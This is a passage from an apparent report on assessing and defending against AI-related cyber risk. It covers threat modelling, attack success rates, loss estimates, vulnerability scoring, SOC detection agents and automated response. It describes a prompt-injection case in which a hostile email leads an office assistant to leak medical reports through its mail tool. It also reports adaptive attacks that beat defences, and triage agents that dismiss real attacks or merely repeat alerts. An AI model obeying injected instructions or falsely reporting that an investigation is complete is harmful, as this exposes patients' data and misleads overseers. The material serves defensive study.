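| D | Denial of service | Inputs that use up computing power | Very long log entries delay alert triage during an attack |
| E | Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | Getting round the model's safety training | An employee talks the assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter |

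The new meanings are narrower than the old ones, and an assessor who read them literally could miss the hail email attack, even though Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify indirect prompt injection under E. The email made the office assistant disclose medical reports through the mail tool rather than from the training data, and it did not need a jailbreak. The insurer should therefore consider both meanings of each letter at every boundary.

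A full list of threats is too long to test at once. Chang and colleagues suggest choosing which threats to test based on business priorities, risk appetite, industry, legal duties and system design. The insurer would test for the theft of medical reports well before it tested for offensive text.

STRIDE-AI scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplies the two scores. A result of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and anything lower is low. In the method's only test, on a sandbox chatbot, defences cut the overall attack success rate from 80% to 15%. The risk score fell from 20 (4 × 5), which is critical, to 10 (2 × 5), which is medium.

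This is weak evidence for the scoring method. The scale defines likelihood by the skill and resources an attack requires, and it has no rule for turning a success rate of 15% into a likelihood score of 2. Some of the published rates also cannot be exact, because each category had 30 trials and 85% of 30 is 25.5. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that they have not yet tested whether different analysts give the same scores.

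Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no public material with which to reproduce STRIDE-AI's analyses, so they tested STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply the original STRIDE. They ran it on a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. The tool fully or partly identified 32 of the 48 threats that the researchers had found with a method designed for agents. Two outside specialists reviewed the 16 threats it missed, and both judged at least 15 valid and distinct. Conventional threat modelling therefore found a large share of the threats in this case, but a company that used it alone would have missed a third of them.

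### From attack success rates to likelihood

Red-teaming can show that an attack is possible, but risk assessors also need to know how often it works. The testers must set the test conditions in advance. For the office assistant, they could count an attack as successful if an invented medical report reaches an outside address. They would also record the model version, the active safeguards, what the attacker knows, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker may learn from failures.

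Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of p. If 5 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Even if every attempt fails, p may be above zero. The testers would need 598 failures in a row to be 95% confident that p is below 0.5%.

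Real attempts are rarely independent, because they often share strengths and weaknesses. Suppose one wording in 100 always works against the assistant and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 100 copies of one randomly chosen email has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends 100 different wordings has a 63% chance. The average success rate per email is 1% in both cases.

The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on screen-based tasks show the same effect. The attacker's chance of success rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 79% by the eighth. Some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the harder ones added little.

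Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the wording, so p rises from one attempt to the next. A test with a fixed list of attacks leaves out this improvement and gives too low a figure. The defence that stopped 98% of a benchmark's attacks stopped only 4% of those adapted to it. The insurer could use the fixed-test rate for crude emails sent to thousands of companies, and the rate from an adaptive test for criminals who target the insurer itself.

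Neither test shows how many attacks will arrive in a year. The insurer has to estimate that from its mail logs and past incidents, which omit the attacks that nobody noticed.

### Impact and expected loss

A leak of medical reports would cost the insurer money for investigators, lawyers, letters to claimants and possibly compensation. AI can also cause losses without a leak. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) lists four scenarios from the insurance company AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI supplier. The insurer's assessors could estimate a separate cost for each.

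Expected annual loss is the number of attacks per year, multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss from each success. All figures in the following example are invented. The office assistant receives 500 hostile messages a year, 0.5% of them succeed, and each success costs $200,000:

500 × 0.005 × $200,000 = $500,000.

The insurer considers a filter that would halve the success rate of attacks. The insurer could also remove the assistant's permission to send mail outside the company. Attacks could then still distort summaries and take up investigators' time, but the loss from each successful attack would fall to $20,000.

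| Treatment | Successful attacks per year | Loss from each | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Filter | 1.25 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| No outside mail | 2.5 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | 1.25 | $20,000 | $25,000 |

The filter would prevent $250,000 of expected loss on its own, but only $25,000 once the assistant could no longer send mail outside. If the filter cost $40,000 a year, the insurer should not buy it as a second measure. Removing the assistant's permission to send outside mail would mean that staff had to send those messages themselves. Even if this took $150,000 worth of their time each year, the remaining expected loss plus the cost of the measure would be $200,000, compared with $290,000 for the filter alone.

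The expected loss is an average, and very different patterns of loss can produce the same average. If the 500 attacks succeed or fail independently, the insurer has about an 11% chance of losing $1 million or more in a year. If instead all 500 messages are copies of one email that works either every time or never, the expected loss is still $500,000, but it comes from a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million. A company might not survive that loss even if it could easily absorb the losses from independent attacks.

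### Treatment, remaining risk and reassessment

The insurer can reduce a risk with controls, avoid it by not using AI for the task, transfer part of it through insurance or a contract, or accept it. Limits on what the assistant can do should usually be the first controls.

Insurance may help less than it appears to. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market had neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI losses. A company can check its own coverage with a grid from the analytics firm CyberCube, described in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026). The grid lists six kinds of AI event against eleven types of policy, and the user marks each combination as covered, unclear or excluded.

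After treatment, a named manager should accept the remaining risk, which is $50,000 a year if the insurer removes the right to send mail outside. This estimate applies only to the system as assessed. If an administrator restored that right for one department, most of that department's original risk would return.

The insurer should therefore reassess the assistant after any of these events:

- The supplier updates or replaces the model.
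- The assistant gains a tool, a permission or a new source of data.
- Someone changes its instructions, filters or approval rules.
- Staff start using it for a different task.
- An incident or newly published attack casts doubt on the earlier tests.

A supplier may not announce every change, so the insurer should also repeat the same test on a schedule. It should interpret small differences cautiously, because a rise from 3 to 8 successes in 1,000 attempts could easily be chance.

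### What CVSS and AIVSS measure

Many security teams rank flaws by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what access they need first, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes these base scores, but NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". The base score leaves out whether criminals are using the flaw and what the affected system is worth to a particular company, so EchoLeak's score would be 9.3 for both a bakery and a hospital.

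OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts CVSS for agents, because the same flaw can do more harm in software that plans and acts by itself. According to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026. The assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

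- how far it acts without approval;
- the reach of its tools;
- how far ordinary language controls its actions;
- its use of information about its surroundings;
- the unpredictability of its behaviour;
- how hard its decisions are to trace;
- its memory between sessions;
- its ability to change identity or role;
- its dependence on other agents;
- its ability to modify itself.

If F is the sum of the ten values, the formula is

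AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T] × M.

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. OWASP tells assessors to use 0.97 for T and 1 for M by default.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal, which causes it to give inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but F is 6.5, so AIVSS adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 5.0. The final score is 7.1, which moves the flaw from low to high severity. In such cases, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on a patch, useful advice that the CVSS score alone would not suggest.

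The formula is less useful for setting priorities among serious flaws. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are critical. The mitigation factor also limits how much a good control can lower the score. In the invented example, removing the mail permission cut the expected loss by 90%, whereas strong mitigations can lower an AIVSS score by only a third. An assessor could also lower the value for tools and recalculate the CVSS score, but OWASP calls the limit on M provisional, and no data support it yet.

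OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but do not measure the distance between them. Averaging the scores is therefore meaningless, and a company should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. However, the formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal ratings. It also weights all ten factors equally, though OWASP does not show that they matter equally.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. The rating reflects what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

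### How far assessors agree

A severity score is of little use if it depends mainly on who assigns it. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 users of CVSS 3.1 to rate common flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this smaller group changed a severity rating. Although 85% of the evaluators considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

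Aviv and colleagues obtained better results for AIVSS. Eight specialists assessed threats to the payment protocol from a set of 25, and any two who rated the same threat put it in the same severity band 92% of the time. Raw agreement can be high just because most threats fall in one band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.98.

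The specialists also had an easier task than the insurer's staff would have. They had practised on two examples, and the researchers had already decided which system design to assess for each threat. The specialists rated the CVSS features and the ten agent factors, but not the strength of mitigations.

Mitigations are harder to judge consistently. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to 60% of the controls and were within one level on 96.7%. They disagreed mostly when a document described a control but nothing proved that anyone enforced it. In AIVSS, a difference of one level can change a flaw's severity category. A flaw that scores 9.9 without mitigations scores 8.2 (high) with partial mitigations and 6.6 (medium) with strong ones.

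Assessors agree even less on broad questions about harm. *Farsight* (2024) had raters judge whether 895 possible harms from AI applications were likely and severe. Average kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Assessors are more likely to agree about whether an agent can send mail outside the company than about whether a leak is "likely".

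Scoring systems also disagree with each other. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems on the same flaws and found almost no agreement beyond chance. This is partly because they measure different things, such as how severe a flaw is or how likely attackers are to exploit it.

### The objection of false precision

Critics can fairly object that multiplying several guesses gives a result that looks like a measurement. Suppose the insurer knows only that it receives between 100 and 2,000 hostile messages a year, that between 0.1% and 2% succeed, and that each success costs between $50,000 and $1 million. Its expected annual loss could then be anywhere from $5,000 to $40 million. A manager who saw only the $500,000 figure could not tell how uncertain it was.

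The insurer can still compare the two controls. The filter halves the expected loss, whatever the number of messages or the original success rate. Removing the assistant's mail permission reduces the loss further than the filter does if it cuts the cost of a successful attack by more than half. The assessors can judge that from what the assistant could still do, even if they don't know how many attacks will arrive.

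Whether a control is worth its price depends on the uncertain figures. A filter that costs $40,000 a year and halves the annual loss pays for itself only if the loss without it exceeds $80,000. The estimated loss could be above or below that threshold, since it ranges from $5,000 to $40 million, so the insurer should first spend a little on a better test and a search of its mail logs.

The comparison can also be wrong. If the filter halved the success rate only against a fixed list of attacks, a skilled attacker might get past it almost every time. The objection therefore rules out a single exact figure, but assessors still have good reason to calculate ranges and prefer controls whose benefit does not depend on the attacker's skill.

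### What is known about actual losses

Companies have little loss data to replace the guesses. Businesses name AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual ranking, but Hinton reports that it is not among the top 20 causes of insurance claims. Confirmed AI losses are still fairly low. Allianz Commercial believes that many more are filed under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's role. The low count may therefore reflect poor records as well as few losses.

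Surveys suggest that incidents are common. In the survey of 501 IT and security leaders, 77% said that an agent at their company had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% had a confirmed case. However, the definition of an incident is broad, and IRONSCALES, which sells email security, paid for the survey. The insurer also cannot derive an attack success rate from these answers, because the rate depends on how many hostile messages each company received. If every company received 500 a year, a success rate of 0.17% would give 57% of them at least one case. With 50,000 messages each, the rate would be 0.0017%.

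General cyber insurance data is more solid but does not isolate AI. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) gives the figures that US state regulators collected for 2025. Insurers reported 56,323 claims, 20% more than the year before. The number of policies rose by 33% to 5.84 million, so the claim rate fell by about a tenth, to roughly one claim per hundred policies. The loss ratio, which is insurers' losses as a share of premiums, rose from 48.7% to 53% while prices fell.

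AI may increase these losses. Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, reports that the cyber insurer Coalition has warned that AI attacks could increase claims and premiums, but this is a forecast. For now, the insurer will learn more about its likely losses from its own costs for past data leaks than from an industry average for AI.

### The entry in the risk register

The assessors record the result in the insurer's risk register. For the office assistant, they could combine the invented figures with the confidence interval from the test of 1,000 emails:

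| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A hostile email makes the assistant send medical reports outside the company |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Evidence | 5 successes in 1,000 test emails, and an estimated 500 hostile messages a year |
| Expected annual loss before treatment | About $160,000 to $1.2 million |
| Treatment | Remove the right to send mail outside the company |
| Expected annual loss after treatment | About $16,000 to $120,000 |
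| Main uncertainty | The test used fixed attacks, so a skilled attacker could do better |
| Next assessment | In three months, or after any change to the model, tools or permissions |

An AIVSS score could help the security team decide which flaw to deal with first, but senior managers cannot compare a score of 8.2 with a bad investment or a lawsuit. Estimating the loss as a range in dollars makes that comparison possible, so the estimate can be included in the enterprise risk profile that Witte describes.

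Managers should not simply add up the worst cases or assume the entries are independent. If the office assistant and the triage agent use the same supplier's model, one new attack could work on both. The insurer could then lose medical reports while the triage agent, which should have raised the alarm, closed the alerts.

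## Detecting attacks with AI

The CSF's Detect function has two categories, continuous monitoring and adverse event analysis. At the insurer, monitoring software records events, such as logins and file transfers, and raises an alert when one looks suspicious. The triage agent and the analysts then work out which alerts come from real attacks. AI can help with both jobs, and NIST's draft profile covers this use of AI under Defend. A detector has to check every event, so it can use only a little computation on each, whereas an agent or analyst can spend minutes on one alert.

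*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) proposes which types of AI agent suit which CSF outcomes, but the proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in a working SOC. Studies of particular detection methods and tools provide better evidence.

### Four detection methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
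| Signatures | Descriptions of known attacks, with frequent updates | Known attacks, usually with few false alarms | New attacks and altered versions of old ones |
| Supervised classifier | Many past events that people have labelled as attacks or harmless | Attacks that resemble the labelled ones | Attacks unlike the training examples |
| Anomaly detection | A record of normal activity | Unusual activity, including some new attacks | Attacks that look normal |
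| Language model with search tools | An alert to start from, access to logs, and computing time | Attacks whose traces it finds and interprets correctly | Attacks that raise no alert or whose traces it fails to find |

A signature is a pattern that describes harmful activity, such as a connection to a known criminal server. Another example, from Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012), is traffic that arrives from outside but carries an internal sender address. An intruder who moves to a new server escapes the old signature until someone updates it. Language models can speed up these updates. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that drafts detection rules from written threat reports, and most of its drafts compiled into working queries. Microsoft has released CTI-REALM, an open-source benchmark for agents that draft such rules.

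A supervised classifier learns from labelled events, as the fraud-scoring model learns from claims that investigators have marked. It can recognise a variant of an attack that no signature describes exactly. Labelling is expensive because an analyst has to investigate each event. Most companies also have few confirmed attacks to train the classifier on.

Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. A simple version calculates the mean and standard deviation of a measurement, such as the amount of data each laptop sends per hour, and flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the amounts follow a bell curve, about 0.3% of harmless values fall outside that range. An insurer with 1,000 laptops would take 24,000 measurements a day and get about 70 false alerts. More elaborate detectors learn sequences, such as what a program usually does after it opens a file.

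A language model can read an alert, request searches of the logs, interpret the results and explain its decision. Using one to read every event, rather than only the alerts, would be expensive. The simplest agent tested in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) processed about 5,000 text fragments per alert. At that rate, reading a million events a day would take 5 billion fragments, while reading 1,000 alerts would take 5 million.

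Language models have also done badly at finding attacks in raw logs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that the LogPrompt system had an F1 score of at most 0.45 out of 1 when it looked for anomalies in incoming logs. F1 combines precision with the share of anomalies found. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes a benchmark in which leading models failed badly at finding malicious events in Windows logs without hints. For now, it makes more sense to have a detector that needs less computing power raise the alerts and a language model investigate them.

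### Unusual activity and malicious activity

An anomaly detector would flag the insurer's claims handlers if they logged in at midnight after a hailstorm to download thousands of photographs, which is very unusual but harmless. It would miss an intruder who used a handler's password to read 30 claim files during office hours, because that looks like an ordinary day's work.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) is the classic account of why companies rarely used machine learning to find anomalies in network traffic, despite many years of research. One reason was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble earlier examples than at finding meaningful new ones. Normal traffic also varies enormously, and mistakes do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. The paper also describes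 a "semantic gap" between finding something unusual and knowing what it means for the company.

A triage agent can narrow that gap, for instance by checking the weather and the staff rota before it escalates the midnight logins. It cannot help with the intruder, because the intruder's activity raised no alert.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are rare. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, and precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000.

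Suppose the insurer has 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless events:

20 × 0.99 = 19.8 true alerts

999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Precision is 19.8/1,019.8, or about 2%. In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of attacks caught and f the false positive rate,

precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f].

Because b is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. A detector that caught every attack would still have a precision of 2%, but cutting f to 0.01% would raise precision to about 17%. Axelsson calculated that even with perfect detection, f would have to be around 0.001% for two-thirds of alarms to be real. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, since a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of events correctly.

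If each alert took an analyst ten minutes, the insurer would need 170 hours of work a day. It therefore uses the triage agent, which in this example keeps 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 98% of the false ones.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Attacks still caught | Analyst hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 19.8 | 1,000 | 2% | 99% | 170 |
| Detector and triage agent | 18.8 | 20 | 48% | 94% | 6.5 |

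The agent saves more than 160 hours a day and misses about one extra attack. Its precision of 48% may still be too low. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the detector and the agent make errors independently, so the agent is as accurate on the detector's alerts as on events in general. But the harmless events that a detector flags are often the ones that look most like attacks, and the agent may misclassify them too. If the agent dismissed only 80% of the false alerts, 200 would remain and precision would be about 9%. If it dismissed none of them, precision would stay at 2%.

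The share of attacks caught hardly depends on whether the detector and the agent miss the same attacks. Suppose that, out of all attacks, the detector catches 99% and the agent would recognise 95%. Together they catch 95% if the agent also misses every attack the detector misses, and 94% if they miss different ones. Testing the agent on alerts from the insurer's own detector removes the need to assume how much the misses overlap.

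Shared mistakes do more harm when one checker is meant to catch what another misses. Tsegai and colleagues gave the same 225 attack alerts to five agent designs, each of which missed between 40% and 70% of them. Twenty-six alerts got past all five, compared with the roughly nine that would have done so if the designs had erred independently.

### Language models in working SOCs

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other companies' systems. In 31% of the questions, they wanted help with commands, often to find out what a command would do. Another 22% were about writing, such as making an incident report clearer, and 11% were about code and search patterns.

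GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred the analysts from giving it confidential data, so it could explain evidence but not gather any. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that the analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. Use grew from fewer than ten questions a day to more than 30, but it was very uneven, and one analyst asked roughly 600 questions. The participants were volunteers at a single company, and Singh and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were correct. The study shows what analysts wanted help with, but not whether GPT-4 helped them catch more attacks.

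Microsoft has studied whether its own product, Security Copilot, helps security teams resolve incidents faster. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared 89 organisations that adopted the tool with 88 similar ones that did not, using 95,522 incidents. There was no significant difference in the first two months, but from the third month adopters' average time to resolve an incident was 30% lower relative to the comparison group. This result was only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049), and most of the alternative analyses gave similar estimates that fell just short of significance.

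The study also cannot show that Copilot caused the improvement. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation that bought Copilot might have used the same budget increase to hire more analysts. They measured resolution time from when an analyst opened an incident, and counted only incidents resolved within 12 hours. The result therefore excludes the time an attack went unnoticed, and wrongly closing an incident in five minutes would have improved the average.

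### A randomised trial of phishing triage

A second Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), avoids the problem of who chooses to adopt a tool by randomly dividing 167 outside analysts into three groups. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and the third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent had set it.

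The product closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only the remaining ones. Bono calculated that analysts who worked this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the group without the agent. The shorter queue accounted for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%.

That figure applies to an agent that makes no mistakes. The agent classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, but only 11 were malicious, and a perfect score on 11 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 24%. In Microsoft's internal tests on larger samples, the agent's precision and the share of malicious emails it caught were both close to 80%. At those rates, the gain would be about fivefold.

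Bono also gave some emails a false verdict to test how much analysts trusted the agent. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who worked without the agent. At these rates, if an agent wrongly dismissed 5% of attacks, reviewers who saw its verdicts would let 2.3% of all attacks through, compared with 0.9% for independent reviewers.

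In the trial, analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless. This suggests that showing analysts the dismissed emails is useful when the agent is imperfect, although Bono concludes that it has little benefit. If the agent missed 20% of all phishing emails, a full review of the dismissed emails would catch about half of those but take up most of the time saved. The insurer could instead have analysts check a random sample of dismissed emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

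### Investigation benchmarks

Benchmarks test many models on the same tasks, but each covers only part of an analyst's work. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) consists of multiple-choice questions about threat reports and about the output of a sandbox, an isolated system that runs malware and records what it does. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains the benchmark's two scores. Exact match gives credit only for choosing all the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of options that are both correct and chosen by the number that are correct, chosen or both. If A and C are correct and a model chooses A, C and D, it gets 0 for exact match and 2/3 for Jaccard. The model receives all the evidence with the question, so it doesn't have to search for any.

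*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models search security logs to investigate an attack. The researchers simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 database tables. Each of the 589 test questions starts from one alert and asks for something several steps away, such as the account an attacker used later. A wrong final answer still earns 0.4 points if it contains the finding one step before the end, and 0.16 for the finding before that. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, whose security products recorded the logs, but Microsoft's Phi-4 model scored 0.085.

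Newer models have done much better on an easier test. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer) tested them on 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public competition in which players investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack.

| Model | Share of points | Searches and other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 1,567 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 1,357 |
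| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 309 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 1,867 |

Each model answered every question three times, and Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per attempt. More searching did not guarantee a better result. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Fable 5 scored somewhat lower because its safeguards against misuse interfered with 5 of its 93 attempts.

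In both benchmarks, the agent is told that there is an attack to find. A SOC agent usually isn't, and it can also get the right answer without investigating. *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls one such shortcut "alert parroting", in which an agent repeats the contents of the alert as if it had discovered them. The benchmark has 794 cases based on 129 patterns of real incidents, and an investigation counts as having found something only if there is concrete evidence beyond the alert.

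### Agents that must decide what to dismiss

ALERT-BENCH, a test by Tsegai and colleagues, is closer to the work of the insurer's triage agent. They replayed four days of recorded activity and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. An agent saw one alert at a time, searched the logs, and then dismissed or escalated the alert. All five agent designs used GPT-4.1, an older model, and even the best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

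The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though they may only have searched for the wrong address or hour. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Asking an agent to review its own decision did not help. One design corrected 16 mistakes this way but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

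Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision. A second agent looks for contradictions and missing evidence without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a separate judge decides or orders further searches. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or if the search has been thorough enough. With the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

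About 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real attacks, on a benchmark where 18% of all alerts were attacks. In the insurer's example, only 2% of alerts are attacks, so with the same error rates AIDA's precision would fall to about 62%.

### Why laboratory results often fail to transfer

In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attacks without a false alarm, a better result than AIDA's. This shortcut would be less reliable at a real company, where broken links cause failed requests too. AIDA's designers had also studied the other agents' failures on the same alerts, so a test on a different attack would be fairer.

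Test data can also leak into a model's training data. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer many of its questions without any tools. Scores on BOTS v1 may therefore partly reflect memorisation. A similar leak can occur when developers split one collection of logs at random to train and test a classifier. Records from the same attack end up in both sets, so the classifier only has to recognise an attack it has seen before. Training on older months and testing on later ones avoids most of this overlap.

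Old datasets also become less useful as attacks and normal work change. A detector that does well on ransomware from 2017 may not detect the theft of cloud access tokens. When the insurer introduced its office assistant, emails written and sent by software became normal, and an anomaly detector trained on the previous year's traffic would have flagged many of them.

Unlabelled attacks are harder to correct for. ALERT-BENCH counts an alert as harmless if it matches no recorded attack, which is reasonable in a simulation where the researchers know what the attacker did. In the insurer's logs, "harmless" only means nobody found an attack. Suppose the logs contain 100 attacks and analysts discovered 60. A detector that catches 54 of those 60 appears to catch 90%, but if it misses the other 40, the true figure is 54%. A classifier trained on these labels may also learn to ignore the intruders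 the analysts overlooked.

### What the insurer should measure

| Measure | Definition | Where the insurer can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | The share of attacks that the detector or agent fails to pass to an analyst | Planted test attacks, checks of dismissed alerts, and incidents that come to light later |
| Precision | The share of escalated alerts that are real attacks | Analysts' final verdicts |
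| Time to detect | The time from the attacker's first action to an analyst's confirmation | Investigations after incidents and exercises |
| Analyst hours | Time spent on alerts, including checks on the agent | Work records |

Missed attacks are the hardest to measure. In the invented example, the agent dismisses about 981 alerts a day, including one real attack. If analysts checked 20 random dismissals a day for 30 days, they would probably find none of the roughly 30 attacks the agent dismissed in that time.

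Planted attacks give more information for the same effort. If a test team staged 100 attacks that set off the detector and the agent escalated all of them, the insurer could be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 3% of attacks of that kind. The test covers only methods the team thought of, so analysts should still check some dismissals. They can pick ones where the agent's searches returned nothing, since ALERT-BENCH found many of the missed attacks among these.

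The insurer should record its slowest detection times as well as the median. If it detected nine intrusions within an hour and the tenth after six months, the median would still be an hour or less.

The four measures have to be read together, because an agent that dismissed every alert would need no analyst hours but would miss every attack. The insurer could run the agent alongside the analysts for a few months and compare their decisions before letting it close alerts by itself. Precision will matter even more where the agent can cut a laptop off the network without approval, since a false alert would then stop an employee from working.

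## Automated response and attacks on the defending AI

After detecting an attack, the insurer has to contain it, which is part of the CSF's Respond function. A company can choose how much of this work to give to AI.

| What the AI does | Typical SOC action | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Condenses 40 log entries about a midnight login into a paragraph | Works out what happened and what to do |
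| Recommends | Suggests locking the account that logged in | Decides, and locks the account |
| Acts after approval | Prepares to cut a server off the network, then waits | Approves or refuses |
| Acts alone | Cuts a laptop off the network | Reviews the action afterwards |

Malatji uses three levels of automation (assisted, augmented and fully autonomous) and links the choice between them to a company's maturity, its appetite for risk and the complexity of the task. The insurer also needs to know how likely an attack must be before each action is worth taking.

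### When acting at once pays

Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack. Acting on a false alert costs C, and failing to act on a real attack costs L. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pL. Acting is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + L).

In a hypothetical example, a missed attack costs $20,000 and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500. Isolating the laptop then has the lower expected cost when p, the probability of a real attack, is above 500/20,500, or about 2%. If wrongly taking down the claims server costs $100,000, the threshold is 100,000/120,000, or about 83%.

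In the earlier detection example, 1.9% of the detector's alerts were real, just below the 2.4% threshold for isolating a laptop. Isolating a laptop on every alert would therefore cost slightly more than it saved. Of the alerts the triage agent passed on, 48% were real, which is well above the laptop threshold but below the threshold for taking down the server.

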